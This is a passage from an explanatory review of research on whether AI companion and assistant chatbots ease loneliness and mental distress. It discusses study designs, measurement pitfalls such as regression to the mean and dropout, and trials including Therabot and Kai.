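The researchers then estimated that feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the general assistant. The chatbot's perceived competence explained less. But people rated their loneliness and the chatbot's listening at the same time, so someone who had cheered up for another reason might have rated it a better listener. The companion also had a human name and was shown as "writing", while the assistants displayed "Processing your request". The experiment shows that the caring version worked better, and feeling heard is a plausible reason.

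The published version adds a check on whether people felt better merely because they had talked about themselves or been distracted. It concludes that neither alone accounts for the effect.

### What users say they gain

Interviews let users describe relief in their own words. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, ran an interview and diary study of 16 young adults with current or former romantic AI companions. Most felt understood, validated and supported, consistent with the feeling-heard results, though some compared the relationship to a drug or an addiction. An autistic man said that when he has a meltdown, he goes to his room, talks to his AI boyfriends, and comes back calm about 20 minutes later. A student who had been crying on the floor before an exam said her companion helped her feel at peace.

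A before-and-after rating would have recorded both, but people also mention things in interviews that nobody thought to put on a scale. One woman takes her medication more regularly because her companion nudges her. A man stopped both medication and therapy because his companion had helped with his exam anxiety. He counts this as a benefit, though Chen and Hiniker note that patients and therapists should usually make such decisions together. The student who cried before her exam said she had become more patient with angry people but worse at comforting anyone.

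Chen and Hiniker found many of these people through online communities for users of companion apps, and ten of the 16 were still in the relationship. Their accounts can describe relief and what else may come with it, but they can't show how often relief happens or whether the companion caused it.

### How 7.5 points of relief can come from nothing

Suppose a person's distress averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they open an app when it reaches 65. Unusually high distress tends to come down by itself, partly because bad moods pass and partly because any single rating includes some chance error that the next one won't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If half of any deviation from the average normally persists to the next reading, the expected score after the session is

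50 + 0.5 × (65 − 50) = 57.5

The ratings then show 7.5 points of relief even if the app has no effect at all. More generally,

apparent relief = (1 − k) × (x − m)

where m is the person's average, x is the score when they open the app, and k is the share of the deviation that persists. Someone with the same average who opens the app at 80 would show 15 points of relief. A useless app would therefore seem to help people most when they were most distressed.

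Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, reports that "the lonelier the individual, the greater the benefit". That may be true, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The evidence would be better if lonely people improved more with the chatbot than equally lonely people did with a comparison activity.

A comparison activity removes the error from the average in the same way. Suppose a developer waits until people open the app with a distress rating of 65, then randomly gives half of them the chatbot and the other half a crossword. Regression affects both groups equally. If the crossword does nothing, that group ends at 57.5. If the chatbot group ends at 54, its ratings have fallen by 11 points, of which the chatbot caused 3.5. Both groups have to start from the same state, because people surveyed at a random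 moment would average about 50, and regression would not lower that average.

Regression to the mean is more likely to distort companies' own data than the loneliness experiments, because people often open an app when they feel bad, whereas the experiments' participants logged on for a paid study. Participants who did nothing for 15 minutes became lonelier, so regression is unlikely to explain the average relief in the chatbot group.

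### Answers that please the researcher

People who can guess what a study is about may give the answer they think the researcher wants. In the week-long experiment, guessing was easy because a comprehension question asked participants to identify loneliness as the topic.

Another 246 people in that experiment only imagined using the chatbot every day for a week. They predicted that each session would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the 5.9 points that real users reported. They may have predicted well, but the result also means that users who felt no different could have produced most of the recorded relief by giving the answers that seemed fitting.

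Some evidence counts against that reading. In the 2023 experiment, people ended up feeling less lonely than they had predicted, so they weren't just confirming their own predictions. De Freitas and colleagues also ran a version in which 713 people rated their loneliness only after the session, so no earlier question drew their attention to it. Loneliness averaged 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 with the assistant limited to grammar and arithmetic. That assistant had barely changed loneliness in the three-way experiment, so it probably didn't cause the gap by making people lonelier.

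Random assignment removes this error only if people expect as much from the comparison activity as from the chatbot. Few people expect help with unit conversion to make them less lonely. Journaling is a fairer comparison because many people already believe it does them good. Sasin reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did.

### Memory for peaks and endings

People need very little memory to rate how they feel now, but they rely on it for reviews, interviews and retrospective questions. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. On another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more total pain. People tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its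 ending, and to give little weight to how long it lasted.

The employee with the bullying manager might therefore remember an hour of going over the manager's insults as a good conversation because it ended with kind words. A designer could raise retrospective ratings by making every conversation end with kind words. Ratings given right after a session have a milder form of this problem, since the ending is still fresh.

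In the diary part of their study, Chen and Hiniker gave people a week to look back through their chats and share key moments, such as how the relationship began and which conversations had been meaningful or difficult. This is a sensible way to learn what mattered to them, but it will favour intense moments, even though one prompt asked about everyday routines. Experience sampling would capture more of the ordinary conversations.

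### A yardstick that moves

A score of 60 for loneliness depends on what the person counts as 0 and as 100, and using a chatbot can change that. Suppose the widow gives a 60 in both March and June. By June she sees more of her sister, and by her March standard she would give a 50. But after three months with a chatbot that listens for as long as she likes, she has come to expect more from company, so she still gives a 60 and the improvement doesn't show in her ratings.

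Several people in the interviews described such a change. One woman said the chatbot had made her notice how little her former boyfriend listened. One man treated Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a "perfect model" and found that people's faults now stood out. If he gave a higher loneliness score than before, he might feel lonelier, or he might be judging the same life more strictly.

A comparison group doesn't correct for changes in how people use the rating scale, because the chatbot may cause those changes only in its users. Researchers can partly check for such changes by asking everyone to rate the loneliness of the same invented person at the start and the end. If those ratings shift, people are probably using the scale differently. Researchers can also ask about things people can count, such as evenings spent with friends.

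### People who stop answering

In the week-long experiment, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the controls, and the main analysis included only those who finished. If the dropouts had stayed and felt no relief, the average relief for the whole chatbot group would have been 4.5 points instead of 5.9. If each session had made them 5 points lonelier, the average would have been 3.4.

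De Freitas and colleagues repeated the analysis with the dropouts' ratings included, and again after matching the two groups on demographics. The similar results are reassuring, but the dropouts gave no ratings after they left. The chatbot sessions took much longer than the control group's survey, so boredom or lack of time may explain the difference in dropout.

The participants could earn a $15 bonus for finishing, which ordinary app users cannot. If only 30% of an app's users remain after a month, and they report 6 points of relief per session, the average across everyone who installed it could be as low as 1.8 even if the sessions harmed no one. To reduce the error from measuring only the users who stay, researchers have to keep contacting people after they stop using the app.

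### What only the person can report

Loneliness is the gap between the connection people have and the connection they want, so a researcher can count someone's visitors but has to ask how many they would like. Friends can also misjudge how someone feels, as they did with the person with OCD who had merely started taking their questions to ChatGPT instead.

The loneliness ratings also changed as expected if they measured a real feeling. They fell a good deal with the companion, fell slightly with the general assistant, and rose when people sat alone. Self-report works best in studies like these, where people are randomly assigned and answer a simple question about how they feel now. The experiments are good evidence that a caring chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a short time.

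### Whether small reliefs add up

The invented example of soothing assumed that each conversation lowers distress by 20 points for two hours. The week-long experiment measured 5.9 points of relief from loneliness, but the researchers took no more ratings until the next day, so they couldn't tell how long the relief lasted. If it lasted two hours, it lowered average loneliness for the day by 5.9 × 2 / 24, or about 0.5 points. If it lasted 12 hours, it lowered the average by about 3 points.

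Researchers could use experience sampling to test whether a chatbot's brief relief adds up. For a month, they could make the chatbot available only on randomly chosen days and ask users throughout every day how lonely they feel. The relief would add up to more good hours if users were less lonely for hours after a session than at the same times on days without the chatbot, and no lonelier on those days than people who never had it. This would hold even if their loneliness at the start of each session never fell.

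A stronger claim is that the relief accumulates, so that people need less of it over time. Showing this would require distress ratings taken before each session to fall faster than those in a comparison group, and to stay lower after the chatbot was withdrawn. A developer who stores only the difference between the ratings before and after each session could not detect such a fall.

In the week-long experiment, loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 in the control group, so there was no sign that the chatbot's benefit accumulated. De Freitas describes the relief as "acute rather than durable". A week may be too short for a lasting benefit to appear, but UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that two weeks of daily chats with a supportive AI reduced students' loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day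 in a journal.

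## Following users over time: what trials and year-long surveys have found

Suppose the widow rates her loneliness at 60 in March, when she starts talking to a chatbot, and at 50 in June. A researcher can tell from these ratings that she is less lonely long after the comfort of any one conversation has worn off, but not why. Her grief may have eased by itself, or her sister may have started visiting on Sundays.

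Longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly, in this case over weeks or months. They can show whether relief lasts, and sometimes which of two changes came first. Their evidence about causes depends on how people came to use the AI. In a randomised trial, researchers assign AI use at random. In a repeated survey, people choose whether to use it, and researchers try to predict later wellbeing from earlier use. In a matched comparison, researchers look for non-users who resembled the users beforehand and check whether the two groups' wellbeing diverges.

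### What the other group was doing

A trial measures a chatbot's effect as the difference between two groups, so the result depends as much on the comparison group as on the chatbot. In an invented example, everyone starts with a loneliness score of 50 out of 100, and a month later the people given a chatbot score 46.

| What the comparison group did | Their loneliness after a month | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
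| --- | --- | --- |
| Waited for access | 49 | −3 |
| Played word games | 46 | 0 |
| Texted a stranger every day | 41 | +5 |

A journalist could honestly report that the same chatbot conversations eased loneliness, had no effect on it, or did worse than conversations with a stranger.

Treatments usually look best when they are compared with a waiting list. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot in which 106 of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating got the chatbot for four weeks while the others waited. That comparison is right for people who would otherwise have no help, but it can't show whether the chatbot did more than another daily activity would have.

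The student trial in which a supportive AI eased loneliness no more than a daily sentence in a journal also compared the AI with a human peer. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow first-year they had never met, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would. According to Li's thesis on the same trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), they registered their plan in advance, which left them less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

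Only the students who texted each other were less lonely at the end. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about 9%. Settling into university can't explain the result, because the other two groups were settling in too.

The same trial also found momentary relief. UBC Psychology reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. A developer who had rated the conversations, or asked students how they felt afterwards, would have had good reason to be pleased with Sam, even though the students were as lonely as before.

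Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. This fits with the students responding in kind more often to a person than to the AI, but the trial didn't test the explanation separately. Students who texted a peer also gained an acquaintance on their own campus, which may have helped regardless of how much support they gave. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. The researchers also stress that they found no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

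### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Like chatting with Replika, the games were a solitary activity that involved typing words. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and completed their activity an average of 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished.

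Guingrich and Graziano found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, relationships or social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others). But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the 95% interval around a difference reaches about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so Replika could have produced a modest benefit or harm that the trial was too small to detect. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which compared warm and cold versions of one AI, had an interval about six times narrower, so its finding of no effect on emotional health is much firmer.

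Guingrich and Graziano did find one difference. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". The Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar on day 14 and gone by day 21. Replika may have made people want company more, or it may have left them unsatisfied. The difference could also be chance, since the researchers compared the groups on five scales in up to four surveys each, and a few such comparisons will look significant even if there is no real effect.

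Their other results bear on whether users can tell if a chatbot has helped them. People who attributed more of a mind to Replika were much more likely to say it had improved their social interactions and relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). But they scored no higher on social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale missed. More probably, people who feel they have been talking to somebody are more inclined to believe it helped them.

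Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group were still using the chatbot, while 62% of the other group were still playing word games. In the student trial, those who had texted a peer were the most likely to carry on, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers. Texting a peer was also the most effective option in that trial, but the word games did no more for participants' social lives than Replika did, despite their higher retention.

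### Minutes that people chose for themselves

The largest of the month-long trials of ChatGPT had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked).

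Across the whole trial, people ended slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues say neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because holidays or the season could have caused both. Their design can only show whether one way of using ChatGPT is better than another. In the revised version of the paper, none of the conditions had a significant effect.

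The first version had reported that people who used voice were a little less lonely than people who used text, and that personal conversations left people a little lonelier. Those comparisons held daily minutes constant. But people spent 4.4 minutes a day using text and 6.2 using the expressive voice, so someone who used text for six minutes was unusually keen, whereas six minutes was typical for the expressive voice. Holding minutes constant therefore meant comparing different sorts of people, which undermined the random assignment that had made the original groups alike.

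The result that held up was that people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Because the researchers didn't assign how long each person used ChatGPT, the trial is no stronger than a survey as evidence that longer use does harm.

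Such a pattern can arise even when a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 users lose a close relationship during the month. Their loneliness is 60 at the end and everyone else's is 40, however much they use the chatbot. Of those who had the loss, 60% become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others. That gives 280 heavy users, whose loneliness averages 48.6, and 720 light users, who average 42.2, a difference of over six points. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this gap, because the losses came later.

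### Which came first

Loneliness can also lead people to chatbots directly. This is reverse causation, and a repeated survey offers a partial check on it, because it records the order of events. In its simplest form, the analysis uses two equations:

loneliness later = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use later = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

The coefficient b should be above zero if chatbot use makes people lonelier, and d should be above zero if loneliness leads people to use chatbots. Both can be true, in which case chatbot use and loneliness increase each other.

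Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, greater use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

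The two measures may pick up different things. Someone can feel more isolated this month while keeping the same friends, and their answer to a question about that feeling will change before their score on a belonging scale does. If so, chatbot use makes people feel lonelier but hasn't yet damaged their relationships. But a single question also contains more random error than a long scale, and a significant result on one measure but not the other is weak evidence that the two differ. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost adds that every measure was self-reported and that an observational study can't settle causes. Even if chatbot use rises before loneliness does, something else may have caused both, since a divorce in April can increase chatbot use in May and loneliness in August.

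The study shows that a company's choice of scale could decide whether it finds its own product harmful. A company that asked only the broad questions could have reported that its companion does no damage to people's social lives, while a rival using only the single question from the same data could have reported that it does.

### Evenings with people and evenings with a character

The most common explanation for harm is that AI use displaces other activities, especially time with people. If a widow talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, she loses only time she would have spent lying awake, but at seven in the evening she might have called her sister instead.

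Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement among users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented or famous characters. They surveyed 1,182 users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Wellbeing at the second survey had no clear direct link to how intensively people used the chatbots at the start, how much they confided in them or whether they used them for companionship.

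The links that Zhang and colleagues did find were indirect. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, when intensive users had slightly lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. People who spent less time with others also had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two links in such a path gives an estimate of its size. For intensity of use, the link from chatbots to time with people was −0.17 and the link from time with people to wellbeing was roughly 0.14, which gives about −0.02. By this route, a person one standard deviation above average in intensity would score 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

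Even this small figure may not reflect displacement. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing, so the answers can't show which came first. Someone who became depressed in the spring might stop seeing friends, turn to a character for company and report low wellbeing, all before the autumn survey. Three of the wellbeing scale's six items also concern loneliness, belonging and support from others, so people who spend more time with others will tend to score higher almost by definition.

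Of the people who took the first survey, 743 (63%) never answered the second. About 700 of them had left the platform through which the researchers recruited, so most didn't drop out because of anything to do with the chatbots. Around nine in ten of the people the researchers could still contact took part. However, those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower wellbeing than those who didn't return. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that fall may reflect who came back rather than a decline over the year. Zhang and colleagues correct for the differences they measured, but unmeasured differences could still affect the results.

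The product also changes over a year. The two surveys ran between September 2024 and May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues could not know what Character.AI had changed in its models or moderation in between. Any long study of AI has this problem, since over two years participants may use several models under one name. A month-long trial can test a single model but may be too short for people's lives to change.

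### Taking the assistant away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested displacement by randomly assigning 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

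| Outcome | 14 days without AI, compared with one day |
| --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Support from others | +0.10 SD |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 SD (not clearly different from zero) |
| Emotional state and broader wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 SD |

Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant can displace contact by answering questions that would otherwise have gone to another person. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Even brief use can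 displace contact in this way, because asking a sister how long to roast a chicken may lead to half an hour of talk about the children, which asking ChatGPT would not. In their written answers, though, only 7.7% described turning to people for something they would have asked an AI, and about 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

This is the best evidence for displacement so far, because the researchers chose at random who gave up AI, but it is fragile. Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third that size, with a p-value of 0.03. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were really no effect. Small effects that only just pass the usual 0.05 threshold tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those in the long break could earn $80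 for completing it, compared with $5.71 for the single-day break. People who have given up AI for two weeks may also expect to have become more sociable, and that may affect their answers.

Dropout also differed between the groups, with about 14% of the long-break group and 26% of the one-day group not completing the final survey. The effect would disappear if the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed by about 0.4 standard deviations, and those who left the long-break group had been typical of it. A gap that large seems unlikely, and the estimate barely changed when the researchers reweighted the data to account for dropout.

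The follow-up result is harder to interpret. Two weeks after the break, people in the long-break group were still less lonely and said they were using AI less. They also felt more competent and autonomous, which they hadn't at the end of the break. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, use didn't clearly differ between the groups. Perhaps people had kept up habits they formed during the break, such as ringing a friend, while going back to ChatGPT for work.

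This study compares regular users with and without their assistant. That differs from giving a chatbot to someone who has never had one, because a new user hasn't yet stopped asking colleagues for help. Consistent with this, people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break.

A survey can also look for displacement before it changes how people spend their time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a four-week ChatGPT trial with the same nine-way design as Fang and colleagues' trial. At the outset, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to talk to an AI and whether they would choose to talk to a human about personal issues. With separate answers, researchers can distinguish people who would talk to an AI as well as their friends from people who would talk to an AI instead, which they can't do from hours of use.

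### A year of Reddit posts

Researchers can follow people over time through their public posts instead of questionnaires. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, the project whose interviews described users rehearsing difficult conversations. They collected the public Reddit posts of 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after each user first wrote in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in general forums about films and cute animals.

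Yuan and colleagues first estimated each person's chance of becoming a Replika poster from their earlier activity, vocabulary and expressions of distress, and compared people whose chances were similar. This is propensity score matching. They then used a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an invented example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among the matched people, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Subtracting the matched people's change removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody, such as a gloomy winter or a change in how people write on Reddit.

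After joining the forums, Replika users wrote more about grief and about other people, which the researchers treat as possible signs of healthy expression. But they also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. But many people start using a companion app because something has just happened to them. If a man's wife leaves in May and he installs Replika in June, his posts may have been ordinary until April, so the matching would pair him with a man whose wife stayed. The first man's posts would become gloomier over the following year with or without the app.

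The measure has its own weaknesses. Computer classifiers labelled the posts, and in tests their average accuracy was around 90%. If 2% of posts really express loneliness, and a classifier is right 90% of the time about both lonely and other posts, it will flag 11.6% of all posts, and fewer than one in six of those flags will be correct. A modest change in what people write about can then look like a change in how they feel. The design builds in such a change, because the "after" year begins with a person's first post in a Replika forum, where members often discuss loneliness and attachment. The posts also span February 2023, when Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users then wrote about their companions as if they had lost someone, so some of the extra grief may have been over Replika itself.

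Still, an increase in suicidal language among users of a product sold as a comfort deserves attention even if the product didn't cause it. At the least, people in serious trouble are using these apps, so a developer can't assume its average user is like the mildly lonely volunteers in the trials.

### Which results conflict

Several findings that seem to conflict cover different lengths of time. De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring chatbot eases loneliness within 15 minutes, while Li and colleagues found no lasting change after two weeks. Sam's effect on mood shows that the same person can feel short-term relief without lasting change.

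The trials and the year-long surveys also cover very different amounts of use. At the average of 5.3 minutes a day, a participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the whole month. Ten minutes a day with Replika for three weeks comes to three and a half hours. So little use is unlikely to harm anyone's friendships. About half of the Character.AI users, by contrast, had been on the platform for more than a year before the first survey. The short trials found no social harm, but that is no evidence against harm from years of heavy use. It is also consistent with the link of −0.02 that Zhang and colleagues report, because a trial with 155 people was far too small to detect a link that weak.

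The evidence is mixed on whether heavier use does more harm. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more minutes a day with ChatGPT ended up lonelier. If the minutes had caused the loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no link between daily time and how much people benefited from the break. This suggests that loneliness led people to use ChatGPT more, rather than the reverse. The evidence is not decisive. The margin of error was about 0.09 standard deviations, so a person one standard deviation above average in daily use could still have gained nearly twice as much as the average participant. Daily time was also self-reported, and the participants mostly used AI for work.

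None of these studies randomly assigned heavy users of companion apps to stop. A researcher could pay a random half of a group of heavy users to give up the app for three months. Every two weeks, the researcher could ask everyone about their loneliness and time with others, and ask those who quit how they used the freed time. If the app does harm by displacing time with people, those who quit should first see others more and then become less lonely. If the app was mainly comforting people who had no one else, those who quit should end up lonelier than those who kept it.

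## Clinical measures: symptoms, recovery and deterioration

Most of the studies that followed users over time asked fairly healthy people about loneliness, mood or friendships. For people who may be ill, clinicians use symptom scales, questionnaires that score a condition's symptoms. Researchers have validated the common ones, partly by checking that trained interviewers usually find the condition in people who score high. The answers cover the past two weeks, so an hour of calm after one conversation should barely change the score.

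### Three short questionnaires

Trials of therapy chatbots mostly rely on the first two scales below, and some add the third.

| | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | WHO-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Depression | Anxiety | General wellbeing |
| Items | 9, such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness | 7, such as worry and restlessness | 5, such as feeling cheerful and waking rested |
| Points per item | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
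| Range | 0 to 27 | 0 to 21 | 0 to 100 (the sum times 4) |
| Better scores | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Usual cut-off | 10 or more | 10 or more (8 in some services) | 50 or less |

On the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, people report how often each problem has bothered them, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). PHQ-9 totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. A total above a cut-off is a reason for a clinician to talk to the person, not a diagnosis. The last PHQ-9 item concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, and a clinician should follow up any answer above 0, whatever the total.

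The WHO-5 statements are all positive and mostly concern pleasant feeling and energy. Clinicians also use the questionnaire to screen for depression, checking further when a score is low.

### What counts as a change

Clinicians call it a response when a patient's symptom score falls by at least half from where it started, and remission when their score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, is below 5. England's NHS Talking Therapies programme counts people as recovered if they start at or above the cut-off for depression or anxiety and finish below both. Deterioration is a worsening too large to be measurement error. Researchers follow up by measuring people again after treatment ends to see whether a change lasted.

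Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 20 to 10 has responded but is still at the cut-off, while someone who goes from 10 to 9 has crossed it, though a single point means very little. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in the UK and China filled in the PHQ-9 themselves and also answered it in conversation with a chatbot. The two sets of scores agreed closely overall, but only 45% of people got the same score both times.

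Researchers use a formula to decide how large a change in one person's score has to be before they believe it:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and r is the scale's reliability, the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than error. Suppose the SD is 5 and r is 0.85. The typical error in a single score is then 5 × √(1 − 0.85), or 1.94 points. The typical error in a change is √2 times larger, or 2.74 points, because both scores contain error. If only measurement error were present, 95% of changes would fall within 1.96 times that figure, or 5.4 points. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a person's score has to change by at least 6 points to exceed that range. With the reliability of 0.91 in the HopeBot comparison, 5 points would be enough.

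This threshold applies to one person. Errors largely cancel out in an average, so with 300 people in each group, a difference of about 0.8 points between the group averages is more than chance would usually produce. An average can therefore change convincingly even if hardly anyone in the group shows a reliable change.

### How an average can hide people who got worse

In this invented example, two chatbots each have 100 users with depression.

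| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHQ-9 score falls | 100 people, by 3 points each | 60 people, by 8 points each |
| Score stays the same | 0 | 20 |
| Score rises | 0 | 20 people, by 9 points each |
| Average change | −3 | −3 |
| Reliably improved | 0 | 60 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 0 | 20 |

A company that published only averages would make the two chatbots look equally good. Chatbot B helps many more people, but it may also be harming 20 in every 100 users. To find out whether it is, the company would need to know how many similar people deteriorate without it. If 25 in 100 people on a waiting list got that much worse, chatbot B may have protected some of its users.

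Researchers commonly estimate that 5 to 10% of adults treated by human therapists also get worse during treatment. HealthDay's *Therapist-Led Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Aids Depression* (2026) describes a trial in which 334 patients received either usual care or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) from a therapist over instant messaging. CBT teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. After six months, the therapy group's depression was clearly lower on average (an effect size of 0.43), but the group had 12 serious adverse events, compared with two in the usual-care group. The researchers judged that none of these events was definitely or probably caused by the therapy. Patients in regular contact with a therapist may also have had more chances to report such events.

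Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how many chatbot users get worse. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but concluded that it remains unclear how often several of them occur. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an experiment with simulated vulnerable users in which 34.4% of interactions with character chatbots led to measurable deterioration. This result is a good reason to test those products on people, but simulated users' PHQ-9 scores can't establish how many real users deteriorate.

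### Therabot against a waiting list

The four-week Therabot trial is the best-known test of a generative therapy chatbot, one that composes its own replies. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited its 210 participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, 2025).

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average falls of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages describe only people who had Therabot, but people on the waiting list also improved. At eight weeks, the last measurement, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points, a little over half as much, on the waiting list.

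The remaining 3.7 points are a substantial benefit, and the gap was about as wide at eight weeks as at four. However, the participants knew which group they were in, and people waiting for something they want may report less improvement than people who have just received it. The researchers also caution that generative systems can become dangerous to users in a crisis if clinicians don't oversee them. The trial is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can help people with real symptoms more than no treatment over two months.

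### Kai, group therapy and three more months

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with a longer follow-up, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*. They randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with Kai (a chatbot used through WhatsApp or iMessage), weekly group therapy led by a clinical psychologist, or a waiting list. The table gives average scores.

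| Scale and group | Start | 12 weeks | Three months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAD-7: Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| GAD-7: group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| GAD-7: waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| PHQ-9: Kai | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| PHQ-9: group therapy | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| PHQ-9: waiting list | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| WHO-5: Kai | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| WHO-5: group therapy | 52.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
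| WHO-5: waiting list | 53.0 | 50.4 | 49.3 |

Kai users did better than people on the waiting list on all three scales, and their advantage lasted, which is the strongest evidence so far that a chatbot's benefit can outlast the treatment. But Kai users' anxiety fell by only 0.9 points, and more than half of their advantage came from people on the waiting list getting worse. The students were living through a prolonged period of stress in Israel, so Kai may mainly have kept its users from getting worse.

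Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety and wellbeing, though not clearly on depression. Group therapy was a weak comparison on anxiety, because students who had it ended up as anxious as those who had no treatment. Groups of about 20 met for 90 minutes a week, while Kai was available all day. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani herself recommends caution and says she wouldn't describe AI as better than therapy. A planned second experiment, listed in ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, would compare Kai with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

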